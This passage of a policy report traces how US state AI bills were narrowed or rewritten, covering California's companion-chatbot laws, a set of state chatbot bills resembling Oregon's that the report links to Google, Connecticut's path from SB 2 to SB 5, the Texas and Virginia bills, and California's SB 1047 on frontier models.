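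The weight-loss example is stronger, because "foreseeably capable" is a demanding test for software that can discuss almost anything. But CCIA didn't mention that companies could have offered minors a version that didn't remember past sessions, which would have taken the product outside the definition. That version would have been a less useful tutor, so students would still have lost something, though less than under a ban.

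### Why some industry groups accepted lawsuits

Technology companies had abandoned Washington's privacy bill over a right to sue that did not include damages. SB 243 lets people sue for damages, so *Tech groups back targeted AI chatbot regulation bill over broader approach* (Pluribus News) described it as unexpected when two groups backed by the technology and venture capital industries praised the bill. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, first opposed SB 243 but later favored it. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, called it "practical, targeted, and workable."

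Companies had an obvious reason to prefer SB 243 once AB 1064 was also advancing. They could also accept the risk of lawsuits because SB 243's duties are easy to meet. A company that knows 10,000 of its users are minors and never sends them the break reminder could owe $10 million, assuming one violation per user and that every user could show an injury. It can avoid this by programming a timer. Under AB 1064, no amount of programming would have made a company as certain of avoiding liability, and the damages had no upper limit.

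Other groups still found the risk too high. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, asked Newsom to veto both bills and said SB 243 "opens the door to speculative lawsuits" that small companies could not afford. TechNet conceded that SB 243 had clearer rules but continued to oppose it.

### The amendments of September 4

SB 243 had been stronger for most of the year. An earlier California Legislature analysis describes a version that required regular audits by independent third parties and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use. The bill's supporters then included Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and the state branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics. CCIA (2025) testified against the bill in July, warning that it could cover tools for tutoring or practicing job interviews.

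On September 4, about a week before the session ended, the Assembly amended the bill. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025) states that the changes "significantly narrow the requirements," remove the audits, exempt certain products and delay the start date. CCIA supported the bill after the changes, saying it would now make children safer without "an overbroad ban on AI products," CalMatters reported. The committee's analysis still listed CCIA as an opponent on September 10, so the switch either came very late or had not yet reached the committee's records.

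Several children's advocacy groups stopped supporting the bill at the same time. Haworth (2025), who directs Tech Oversight California, withdrew the group's support in a September 7 letter to Padilla. Common Sense Media, the pediatricians and Mothers Against Media Addiction also withdrew theirs. The pediatricians feared that a law this weak could "mislead parents and users" into thinking that children were safe.

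Haworth objected to weaker notices and protections for minors, exemptions for video games and smart speakers, the loss of audits, and a delay in reporting until July 2027. The loss of audits matters most because it leaves outsiders with little way to check whether a company's suicide protocol works. The annual reports will show how often a company referred users to a crisis line, but they won't include cases where it should have made a referral and didn't.

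The exemptions are narrower than she suggests in her letter. A chatbot in a video game is exempt only if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. A smart speaker is exempt only if its assistant does not sustain a relationship with the user and is unlikely to provoke an emotional response. The game characters and speakers that would worry parents most are therefore still covered.

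The digital-rights group EFF, a critic of the technology industry, had opposed the stronger version. It argued that the limits on rewards restricted speech and applied to adults as well as children, and that nobody had shown chatbot addiction to be serious enough to justify them. The amendments removed those limits but kept the suicide protocol, which EFF had also opposed.

Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had helped shape the amendments. Padilla said he had worked "very collaboratively" with the governor's staff, and that protections need a governor's signature as well as legislators' votes. Two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, compared with about $94,000 for Common Sense Media and $1,500 for Tech Oversight California. Those totals include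 lobbying on other bills. Because the governor's office and the lobbyists wanted similar changes, the record doesn't show which was responsible for any particular cut.

### Newsom's decision

SB 243 passed the Assembly 59 to 1. AB 1064, which Attorney General Rob Bonta supported, passed the Senate 31 to 6 and then the Assembly 60 to 8. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had backed each other's bills and hoped that Newsom would sign both. On October 13 he signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

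In his veto message, Newsom wrote that AB 1064 "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and that teenagers needed to learn how to use AI safely. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, notes that this echoed the industry's argument. Newsom also said children would be protected by SB 243, but he overstated what it does. He said it would prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors. The law requires only reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and direct encouragement of sexually explicit conduct, so it could leave out explicit written conversations.

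This comes close to displacement, since both chambers passed a stronger bill and a lighter one, and only the lighter one became law. It is unclear whether Newsom would have signed AB 1064 if it had been the only bill on his desk. His objection to a possible ban didn't depend on SB 243, so he may well have vetoed AB 1064 anyway. But without SB 243, a veto would have meant telling grieving parents that California would do nothing that year.

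AB 1064 might not have taken effect even if the governor had signed it. The Senate committee's analysis mentions two earlier California laws on children's internet use that courts had blocked while companies challenged them.

### From rival ballot measures to a 2026 law

Newsom promised to work on another bill in 2026, but Common Sense Media and OpenAI first each prepared a ballot measure on children and chatbots. CalMatters reported that OpenAI's measure mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Each measure provided that if voters approved both, only the one with more votes would take effect.

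Two competing bills in a legislature may both fail, as Maine's privacy bills did. With these ballot measures, voters could have approved both, and the less strict one could have cancelled the stricter one. If 60 percent had voted for Common Sense Media's measure and 62 percent for OpenAI's, only OpenAI's would have become law. That outcome was quite possible, because many parents would presumably have voted for both.

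The two sides merged their proposals on January 9, 2026, as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate or check users' ages, and banned advertising targeted at children and the sharing of their data without parental consent, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Common Sense Media said it also strictly limited minors' use of companion chatbots and called it the strongest measure of its kind in the country. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 only months earlier, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*.

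Common Sense Media also made a concession in the merged text, which left out a clause that would have let families sue AI companies over harm to children, according to a news report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Decrypt reported that more than two dozen groups, including Encode AI and the Center for Humane Technology, later wrote to OpenAI that the measure restricted families' claims and defined harm too narrowly. The groups asked the company to drop the measure while legislators worked on a bill. One critic told LAist that changing the measure after voters approved it would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature, making it hard to respond to new dangers.

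Unlike AB 1064, neither compromise combined strict duties with a family's right to enforce them, which suggests that companies most wanted to avoid that combination. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress accepted lawsuits when the duties were light, while OpenAI accepted heavier duties in a text without the clause on lawsuits.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media had said they might withdraw the measure if the legislature acted, which it did before the November election. Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it limits how long minors can use chatbots, requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and exposes companies to liability if they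 fail to act. Companies must also assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it, according to *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (Associated Press, 2026).

Bauer-Kahan co-authored the bill, and OpenAI supported it. A version that predates the signing, as summarized by the California Legislature, let a harmed child sue for actual and punitive damages and let prosecutors seek up to $15,000 for each intentional violation. It also restored the audits Padilla had given up a year earlier.

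SB 1119 built on SB 243 within a year, as Newsom had said a new bill should. But much of the pressure for the bill came from elsewhere, including the lawsuits, the threat of a ballot measure and advocates who had refused to treat SB 243 as enough. SB 1119 also lets companies continue to offer companion chatbots to minors without first showing that the chatbots aren't foreseeably capable of harm, so the industry's objection to AB 1064 prevailed on that point.

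### Six bills that resembled Oregon's

Chatbots were one of the most active areas of state technology policy in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, almost evenly divided between Democratic and Republican sponsors. Oregon's SB 1546, one of the first to pass that year, requires safety measures for chatbots and lets individuals sue.

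Transformer's March 2026 investigation, *Six states, one playbook*, identified six bills with nearly the same structure as Oregon's: Colorado's HB 1263, Hawaii's SB 3001, Arizona's HB 2311, Georgia's SB 540, Nebraska's LB 1185 and Idaho's SB 1297. They typically required chatbots to state regularly that they were not human, and companies to prevent responses that encouraged suicidal thoughts and to report referrals to mental health services. Minors got further protections, such as a ban on sexual content. The bills differed from Oregon's in three clauses.

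Suppose a 15-year-old opens a search page without signing in and starts talking to its built-in chatbot. She asks for help with tenth-grade biology and later mentions that she has been hurting herself.

Every bill except Georgia's had an exemption for chatbots inside another service, so whether any of the rules apply depends first on whether a chatbot qualifies for it. A search company could say that its chatbot was a feature of the search page, in which case it would not have to respond to a child's remark about self-harm at all. A company that offered a similar chatbot as a separate app would have to respond. This difference has little to do with the risk to the child, but it matters a great deal to Google and Meta, which put chatbots inside products that people already use.

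Even if the chatbot is covered, the extra protections apply only if the company knows, with the degree of certainty the bill requires, that she is a minor. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty." Her biology question suggests she is a teenager, but a parent or tutor might ask the same thing, so the company could argue that it wasn't certain. That argument would be much weaker if she typed that she was 15. Arizona's bill protected only "an account holder who is a minor." She has no account, so she would not qualify even if she gave her age.

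The remaining clause covers what happens if the company breaks the rules and she is harmed. Under Oregon's law, she could sue. All six bills limited lawsuits in some way, and the strictest allowed only the attorney general to enforce the law. A busy state office would be unlikely to pursue a case over a single conversation on a search page, or even to hear about it.

### What is known about Google's part

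The six bills probably had a common source besides Oregon's law. Legislators in six states could easily have copied Oregon's structure on their own, as some did with Virginia's privacy law. They are less likely to have independently changed Oregon's law in similar ways, in similar words, and always in companies' favor.

Transformer was able to connect one company, Google, to the bills. Google publicly supported those in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives proposed changes to the Hawaii text at a House hearing on March 18. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the carve-outs or the company's role in them.

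The claim that Google wrote the shared text is an inference from the similar wording and from who would benefit. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project said technology lobbyists routinely supply complete bills and then use other groups to create the appearance of local support, but she did not identify a specific draft. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" and had worked with legislators provision by provision.

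Bagchi's account could explain the similarities even if the bills had no common draft. If a company asks for the same three changes in every state, the bills will look alike. Whether Google supplied a whole bill or only the clause that excluded her makes no difference to the teenager on the search page, but it matters for judging the sponsors. A legislator who accepts an amendment after hearing objections to it has made a more deliberate choice than one who introduces a finished text.

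### The consumer groups' model

Consumer groups had a template ready this time, unlike in Virginia in 2021. The Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, published it in January 2026. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, cover any automated system that simulates conversation, so the chatbot on the search page would be included. The model bill:

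- bars companies from using chats to target advertising, and from training AI on minors' chats;
- requires a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start, every hour, and whenever a user asks;
- requires companies to assess risks every month under rules set by the attorney general;
- lets users sue over privacy violations for at least $5,000 each, and over missing notices for at least $5,000 in total;
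- makes a company liable for any injury that its chatbot causes a user, even if the company took all reasonable care.

Most of these rules protect users of every age, so the 15-year-old would not have to prove her age. Where age matters, the model applies if the company "knows or should know" from the circumstances that a user is a minor, and her biology question might be enough to show that she is.

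Ben Winters, one of the drafters, told Bloomberg Government that companies that don't sell people's data or use it for targeted advertising "don't have anything to worry about." Under the liability clause, however, a company that did neither could still owe damages for an injury it had taken every reasonable precaution to prevent. Lawmakers apply similar rules to defective products, and the drafters compare chatbots to chargers that start fires. But tracing a fire to a charger is usually easier than tracing self-harm to a conversation, and courts would have to decide case by case whether a chatbot caused the harm.

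By early February, lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont had introduced bills based on the model bill, and its backers were talking to legislators in eight more states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). Arizona thus had, in the same session, both a consumer-group bill and one that Google supported.

### The privacy argument against age checks

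The industry defends narrow age tests by arguing that broader ones would make companies collect more data. Bagchi said there was "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive." His group believes even Hawaii's wording could push companies to check ages or study how people behave online.

This objection is weak against a test of actual knowledge, since a company that learns nothing about a user's age has no duty under it. It is stronger against "reasonable certainty," and stronger still against "should know" or the test that AB 1064 would have applied from 2027. If a company has to treat everyone as a child until it has reasonably determined otherwise, it will want evidence from adults too, which could be an identity document, a face scan or an estimate based on past searches. A teenager who wants to ask about abuse at home without signing in may have more to fear from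 such a check than most users.

Some companies have accepted age checks despite the burden. OpenAI agreed to them in the merged ballot measure, although the Chamber of Progress, which has OpenAI as a member, was warning against them in Hawaii. The checks are easier for a company whose users mostly have accounts than for one that runs a public search page.

States can avoid much of the problem by protecting users of all ages, as the People-First bill mostly does. A company then has no reason to ask a user's age before offering a crisis line or disclosing that the chatbot is a machine. This works less well for limits on sexual content or time spent, which many adults would resent and which raise the free-speech concerns EFF pressed in California. For those limits, legislators have to choose between requiring age checks and leaving some children unprotected.

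### Which bills became law

The table combines Transformer's account of the six bills with the list of enacted laws in *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis by two lawyers.

| State and bill | Google's public support | Mid-March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 1263 | Not reported | Committee hearing postponed | State has a chatbot law |
| Georgia SB 540 | Not reported | Passed the Senate | State has a chatbot law |
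| Idaho SB 1297 | Not reported | Amended in the Senate | State has a chatbot law |
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Yes | Stalled in committee | State has a chatbot law |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Yes | Passed the Senate | Chatbot bill awaiting the governor's signature |
| Arizona HB 2311 | Yes | Passed the House and a Senate committee | No chatbot law |

Nebraska's chatbot law may have come from a different bill, since LB 1185 had not moved for a month when Transformer expected it to die. Colorado's chatbot law is separate from the state's general AI law. By February, lawmakers had introduced the People-First bill in two states, Arizona and Vermont, and neither state had a chatbot law in June.

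According to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), the Trump administration's executive order on AI regulation asked Congress to leave state child-safety laws alone. The threat of federal preemption therefore gave legislators less reason than usual to settle for a modest child-safety bill.

Eleven states had chatbot laws by June, and Eichen and Leong found them more alike than different. All of them, and Hawaii's bill, combine a few rules for all users with further protections for minors, including limits on sexual content and on some manipulative or human-like behavior. Not every state adopted the lighter clauses. In the spring, IAPP listed private rights of action among the features spreading from state to state.

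The laws differ most in which chatbots they cover. Those in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are the broadest. They cover any publicly available conversational AI service that "primarily simulates human conversation," whether or not it is meant as a companion, so they apply to far more products than a companion-chatbot law like SB 243. A search company could still argue that its page primarily finds websites, and that the chatbot the 15-year-old was talking to is only one part of it.

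## Narrowing a bill before it passes: Connecticut and Texas

Senator James Maroney of Connecticut needed three sessions to pass a broad AI law that covered private companies. Before it passed in 2026, he dropped his original bill's requirements that companies look for discrimination and reduce it, largely to satisfy Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat. In Texas, a Republican sponsor replaced his own broad bill within a single session, and in Virginia, the governor vetoed a bill that already contained concessions to business.

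### Two Senate votes and no House vote

Maroney's first AI bill applied only to the state government and required it to disclose its use of AI. Lamont signed it in 2023, according to CT Mirror (2025). The 2024 bill, SB 2, applied to private developers and deployers. It aimed to curb bias in AI systems and borrowed some of Workday's wording. The Senate passed it 24 to 12 on party lines, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) from the Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA), a statewide lobby.

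Lamont, a former businessman, worried that SB 2 would stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier, the Associated Press (2024) reported. *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that he also opposed regulating AI state by state. Colorado's legislature was about to pass a similar bill, so Connecticut would not have been the only state with such a law, but that didn't address his objection to separate state laws.

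Maroney narrowed the bill in April, though not enough for Lamont. "We're stuck between him and the governor," said House Speaker Matt Ritter, also a Democrat. Connecticut Public (2024) explained that Ritter could have kept the bill off the House floor and spared Lamont from openly threatening a veto. But Ritter wanted the administration to state the threat outright, and Lamont did. The bill died on May 8 without a House vote.

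Maroney promised to return with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition," according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) told legislators that his 2025 bill, again numbered SB 2, kept the 2024 bill's core protections but covered more kinds of technology. The Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information complained that the new bill was weaker because it required fewer public disclosures and defined discrimination more narrowly. Both could be right, since a bill can cover more systems while requiring less disclosure about each.

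The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) summarizes SB 2 and the testimony on it. The bill would have required companies to assess whether a system that made consequential decisions could treat people unfairly because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. If the risk was high, they would have had to publish a plan for reducing it and keep the plan up to date. Someone who lost a job or an apartment because of a system's decision would have received an explanation and a chance to correct wrong data. Companies that reported a problem and fixed it promptly would not have faced penalties.

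On May 14, 2025, hours before the Senate voted, Maroney removed two key sections on discrimination by algorithms. Earlier that day he had planned only to soften them, by rewarding companies for taking preventive steps instead of requiring them to, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. The Senate passed the revised bill 32 to 4. It still required companies to tell consumers when they were using AI, what data it used and what it was deciding, according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*. Lamont threatened another veto, and Ritter again declined to call a vote.

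The concession had won Maroney eight more votes in the Senate but not the governor's support. In both years, the bill passed the Senate with at least the two-thirds majority that each chamber needs to override a veto. House leaders never put the bill to a vote, so Lamont never had to veto it, and it is unknown whether the House had the votes to override him.

### Whether industry had a rival text

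In 2025 businesses preferred Governor Lamont's bill, SB 1249. It would have published state data for AI developers, created a venture fund for AI and quantum startups, and set up a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies test products under relaxed rules. Under the bill, blaming an AI system would generally not have been a defense to a legal claim, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025).

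CBIA's *AI Legislation Targets Innovation Economy* (2025) praised SB 1249 and mentioned SB 2 mainly as a possible burden on small businesses. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *SB 1249, An Act Addressing Innovations In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) endorsed the governor's bill. Twelve days later, the association opposed SB 2 and asked for an exemption for health care. SB 1249 counts as an industry-backed alternative because affected businesses openly preferred it and it required less of them, though nothing in the hearing record indicates that they wrote it.

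The same committee approved both bills on March 21, and neither became law. SB 1249 got no further than the Senate calendar, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so it did not displace SB 2.

Technology companies disagreed about SB 2, much as they had about California's AB 2930. Workday supported its framework, including a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm). But it wanted a narrower definition of "substantial factor" and objected to disclosing the results of customers' testing, because developers often cannot see customers' data. The Business Software Alliance supported letting only the attorney general enforce the bill. The State Privacy and Security Coalition (SPSC) wanted to label systems "high risk" only if no human reviewed their decisions. That would have brought back the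 main weakness of the Workday model, since almost any employer can say that a person signed off.

Some civil-rights groups thought even the strict version was too weak. The Connecticut chapter of the ACLU objected that a company would have to complete an impact assessment but would not have to correct any discrimination it found. The state conference of the NAACP opposed the bill unless legislators closed its loopholes.

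Lamont's economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, made many of the same arguments as the bill's business opponents. He testified that existing discrimination law was enough, that regulating early was risky, and that companies might leave the state. After the bill died, CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025) credited "strong opposition from the business community and the Lamont administration." Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) blamed only the veto threat.

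The veto threat better explains the cuts. Maroney made the largest cut while trying to win over Republicans, the House and Lamont, and Ritter based his decisions on what Lamont would sign. Business opposition may have helped persuade Lamont, but he had his own reasons, and testimony can't show how much lobbyists influenced his position.

No industry draft is documented for SB 5, the bill that passed in 2026. At its March 4 hearing, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), CCIA asked legislators to pause the bill, NetChoice told them to pass only the bill's workforce programs, and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association (NECTA) instead supplied wording that would have limited the hiring rules to decisions no person oversees. Microsoft sent language to narrow the definition of a companion chatbot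 in Lamont's separate bill, SB 86, so that it would not cover office software.

A hearing record would not include text that a company sent privately, as Workday did when it sent its model text to Maroney. Lobbying totals would not reliably show industry involvement either, since SPSC spent very little in Connecticut while negotiating the state's privacy law.

### What SB 5 dropped and what it added

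After the 2025 defeat, Maroney said he was still concerned about algorithms in housing and employment but had to recognize political realities, according to IAPP's *Why targeted AI action could be the path for US regulation*. He now hoped for general transparency rules, like the ones on profiling that Connecticut added to its privacy law that year.

Lamont also wanted to pass two bills of his own in 2026. SB 86 covered chatbots and a regulatory sandbox, and HB 5037 covered children's use of social media. Unions criticized SB 86, and a local of the Communications Workers of America said it lacked many of SB 5's protections, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) on the bill. Maroney then added parts of both of the governor's bills to SB 5, so Lamont could not veto Maroney's rules without also vetoing his own. The Senate passed SB 5 by 32 to 4 and the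 House by 131 to 17 on May 1, according to CT Mirror. Lamont signed it in late May.

The table compares the last two versions of SB 2 with the enacted law, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes it.

| | SB 2 in committee, 2025 | SB 2 as the Senate passed it, 2025 | SB 5 as enacted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Companies must assess systems and keep a plan to reduce risk | Key sections removed | No required audits or assessments, but courts may consider a company's testing for bias |
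| Developers | Disclose how they tested a system | Many duties removed | Give employers information about hiring and management tools |
| Deployers | Explain adverse decisions and allow corrections and appeals | Tell consumers about the AI, its data and its decisions | Tell applicants and workers about the tool, its purpose and its data |
| Frontier AI developers | No whistleblower rule | No whistleblower rule | May not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks |
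| Companion chatbots | No specific rules | No specific rules | Suicide protocols, disclosure that the chatbot is not human, and extra protections for minors |
| Large layoffs | No AI notice | No AI notice | Employers must tell the state if layoffs are related to AI |

SB 5 covers more subjects than SB 2 did but requires less on automated decisions. Its rules on those decisions apply only to employment, while SB 2's would have also covered schools, housing, insurance, health care and government services. SB 5's rules also apply only to tools that "meaningfully alter" the outcome. Colorado's 2024 law required only that a tool's output be capable of altering the outcome.

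The bill lost some protections for workers late in the session. In March the committee's version still let people correct outside data that an employer had used, provided for human review where technically feasible, and required notice after a decision. The American Staffing Association called the notice requirement unworkable. FPF's summary of the enacted law lists none of these three provisions among employers' duties. The committee's version had treated testing for bias as a defense to discrimination claims, while the enacted law only lets courts and the state's human rights commission consider it. That change could hurt an employer whose testing was superficial.

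Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers who advise businesses, point out that SB 5 does not address "algorithmic discrimination," the term that alarmed companies in other states. It does provide that using an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination claim. Governor Lamont's 2025 bill contained much the same rule, so his approach to discrimination prevailed, while the notices came from Maroney's side.

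NECTA had also complained that the hiring rules gave companies no time to fix violations. The enacted law allows 60 days, but only through the end of 2027. The notice duties begin on October 1, 2027, so the 60-day period will apply to those duties for just three months.

The attorney general enforces the hiring and chatbot rules. Several unions had asked for a private right of action, and the state's AFL-CIO also wanted an impact assessment before any employer used an automated tool, but they got neither. People can sue over violations of the social media rules, however, which began as a proposal from Governor Lamont and Attorney General William Tong. The governor evidently did not object to private lawsuits in every kind of technology law.

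Narrowing alone does not explain why Lamont accepted SB 5, since the 2025 Senate version had already lost its main discrimination sections. SB 5's decision rules covered fewer fields, but the bill also contained things he wanted. CT Mirror reported that several House Republicans spoke for the bill, saying that many of their worries about its effect on small businesses had been addressed.

### The multistate working group

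Maroney had help from legislators in other states. In May 2023 he told Pluribus News that he planned to bring together state lawmakers interested in AI. The group began with more than 60 members and grew to over 200 from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter signed by members including Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California and Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, promised draft model bills for 2025 and invited outside comments on them. Members did not commit to endorsing one another's drafts.

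The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), whose corporate funding had been controversial in Virginia, ran the group's meetings and administration. Its *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* describes FPF as a "neutral facilitator" and states that legislators set the agenda. A Workday executive also presented the company's ideas, and Bethany Abbate spoke for the Software & Information Industry Association in January 2025 (Abbate, 2025, *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*).

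The group was an efficient place for companies to lobby because one presentation could reach legislators from dozens of states before they had settled on their definitions. The Business Software Alliance valued this coordination and told Connecticut legislators that AI rules work best when they work across markets. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Connecticut's bill imitated European regulation, which he called "disastrous," and cited Colorado's law as a warning.

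FPF stopped coordinating the group by February 25, 2025. The next day Connecticut held its hearing on SB 2, and FPF submitted testimony recommending "a more targeted, risk-based approach." FPF had just been the group's neutral administrator and was now urging the group's founder to narrow his bill. FPF gave this advice openly, and it may have been sound, but it was also advice that companies could welcome.

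The group's members did not see themselves as the industry's partners. Even if the group was a channel for industry ideas, it also produced bills that much of the industry wanted to defeat. When the U.S. House considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws that May, the members prepared a letter against it, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado of Virginia thought the proposal was part of a coordinated industry effort to stop state bills. Her own AI bill had already failed after the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked her governor to veto it.

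### A rewrite in Texas and a veto in Virginia

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed HB 1709 in Texas in late 2024. Technology companies and free-market groups attacked it. Capriglione defended it to Pluribus News, citing "algorithmic biases" and "censorship concerns" as reasons to demand accountability, but on March 14, 2025, he filed a much narrower bill, HB 149. The House passed HB 149 by 146 to 3 in April, and it became law on June 22.

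The advocacy group Transparency Coalition reports in *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) that the key elements of the new bill, HB 149, applied largely to government agencies. Capriglione told IAPP that restricting government was "actually easier to get done because it's a public process." HB 149 dropped the special rules for high-risk systems that were a substantial factor in consequential decisions. It instead prohibits developing AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate," and a disparity between groups is not enough to prove that intent.

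Capriglione replaced his bill in response to opposition, and no company is known to have supplied the replacement. National politics had also shifted. He wrote the first bill before President Trump returned to office, and by June Congress was considering its moratorium. In his signing message, published by the Office of the Texas Governor, Governor Greg Abbott noted that it was unclear what form federal law would ultimately take.

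Maldonado's HB 2094 followed the broader model that Capriglione abandoned. Developers would have had to disclose the risks and limits of AI used in consequential decisions and try to prevent discrimination. Deployers would have had to adopt a risk management plan or follow one of several industry-supported frameworks, IAPP reported. Even so, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that legislators should rely on existing laws first. Both chambers narrowly passed the bill in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24.

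Virginia's bill was considered friendlier to business than Colorado's law, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025), but Youngkin still called it burdensome. In his veto message, he put developers' compliance costs at nearly $30 million, according to National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025). The Chamber of Progress had estimated $224 million for Connecticut's SB 2, although Connecticut has less than half Virginia's population. The bills differed, and the estimates may have covered different companies, but such a large gap is a reason to distrust both.

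The hiring tool in the earlier example passed men at twice the rate of women. From October 2027, a Connecticut employer using such a tool must tell a woman it screens out that it uses the tool, what the tool is called, what kinds of data the tool uses and how the tool assesses them. She would not learn the pass rates, and the employer would not have to calculate them. But knowing that software was involved would give her somewhere to start if she suspected discrimination, and the employer could not defend itself by blaming the tool.

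In Texas, a difference in pass rates alone would not show a violation of HB 149. A rejected applicant would also need evidence that someone intended to discriminate, which applicants rarely have. Because the ban covers only unlawful discrimination, it mainly adds new penalties for conduct that was already illegal. The law is more useful to people dealing with state agencies, which must adopt policies on how they use AI.

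Virginia's veto left the rejected applicant with only older discrimination laws, which she could also use in the other two states. A 2024 executive order still required companies that contract with Virginia's agencies to meet AI standards, Ogletree Deakins noted, but it would not affect most private employers. On the day of the veto, Youngkin signed another of Maldonado's AI bills, according to Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025). That bill extended defamation law to AI-generated content, so it would not help the applicant find out why she was rejected.

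## Rewriting at the governor's desk: frontier AI bills in California and New York

Governor Ned Lamont shaped Connecticut's AI law by threatening to veto earlier versions. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had a more direct method, because governors there can negotiate changes to a bill that both chambers have already passed. In December 2025 she proposed replacing the text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with language close to a California law, SB 53. California had passed SB 53 only after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill.

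These bills cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which lawmakers usually define by the computing power used to train them. The bills are meant to prevent rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harms," which included mass casualties from weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. A developer would have had to:

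- write a detailed safety protocol before training began, and follow it;
- be able to shut down promptly both the training and every copy of the model under its control;
- test the model before release, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests;
- hold the model back if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

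The bill also imposed a duty of care to prevent critical harms. A court judging whether a developer had met that duty could compare the developer's protocol with those of similar companies. The attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation hurt someone or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that meant up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one.

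SB 1047 gave people harmed by a model no new right to sue. Such a right had turned companies against Washington's privacy act, but they fought SB 1047 even without it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, recalled in a December 2026 post on X that all the large companies disliked the bill far more than most legislation. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes the full post. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, and several other California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it, KQED reported.

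Anthropic tried to change the bill rather than stop it. Amodei wrote that he had spent weeks on the text, drafted several alternative structures, and written most of the letter to the legislature proposing amendments. He then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic published a letter of cautious support, and Amodei phoned the governor to repeat that support.

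The amendments Amodei describes count as an industry-backed alternative, although he wanted the bill to pass, unlike the lobbyists who abandoned Washington's privacy act.

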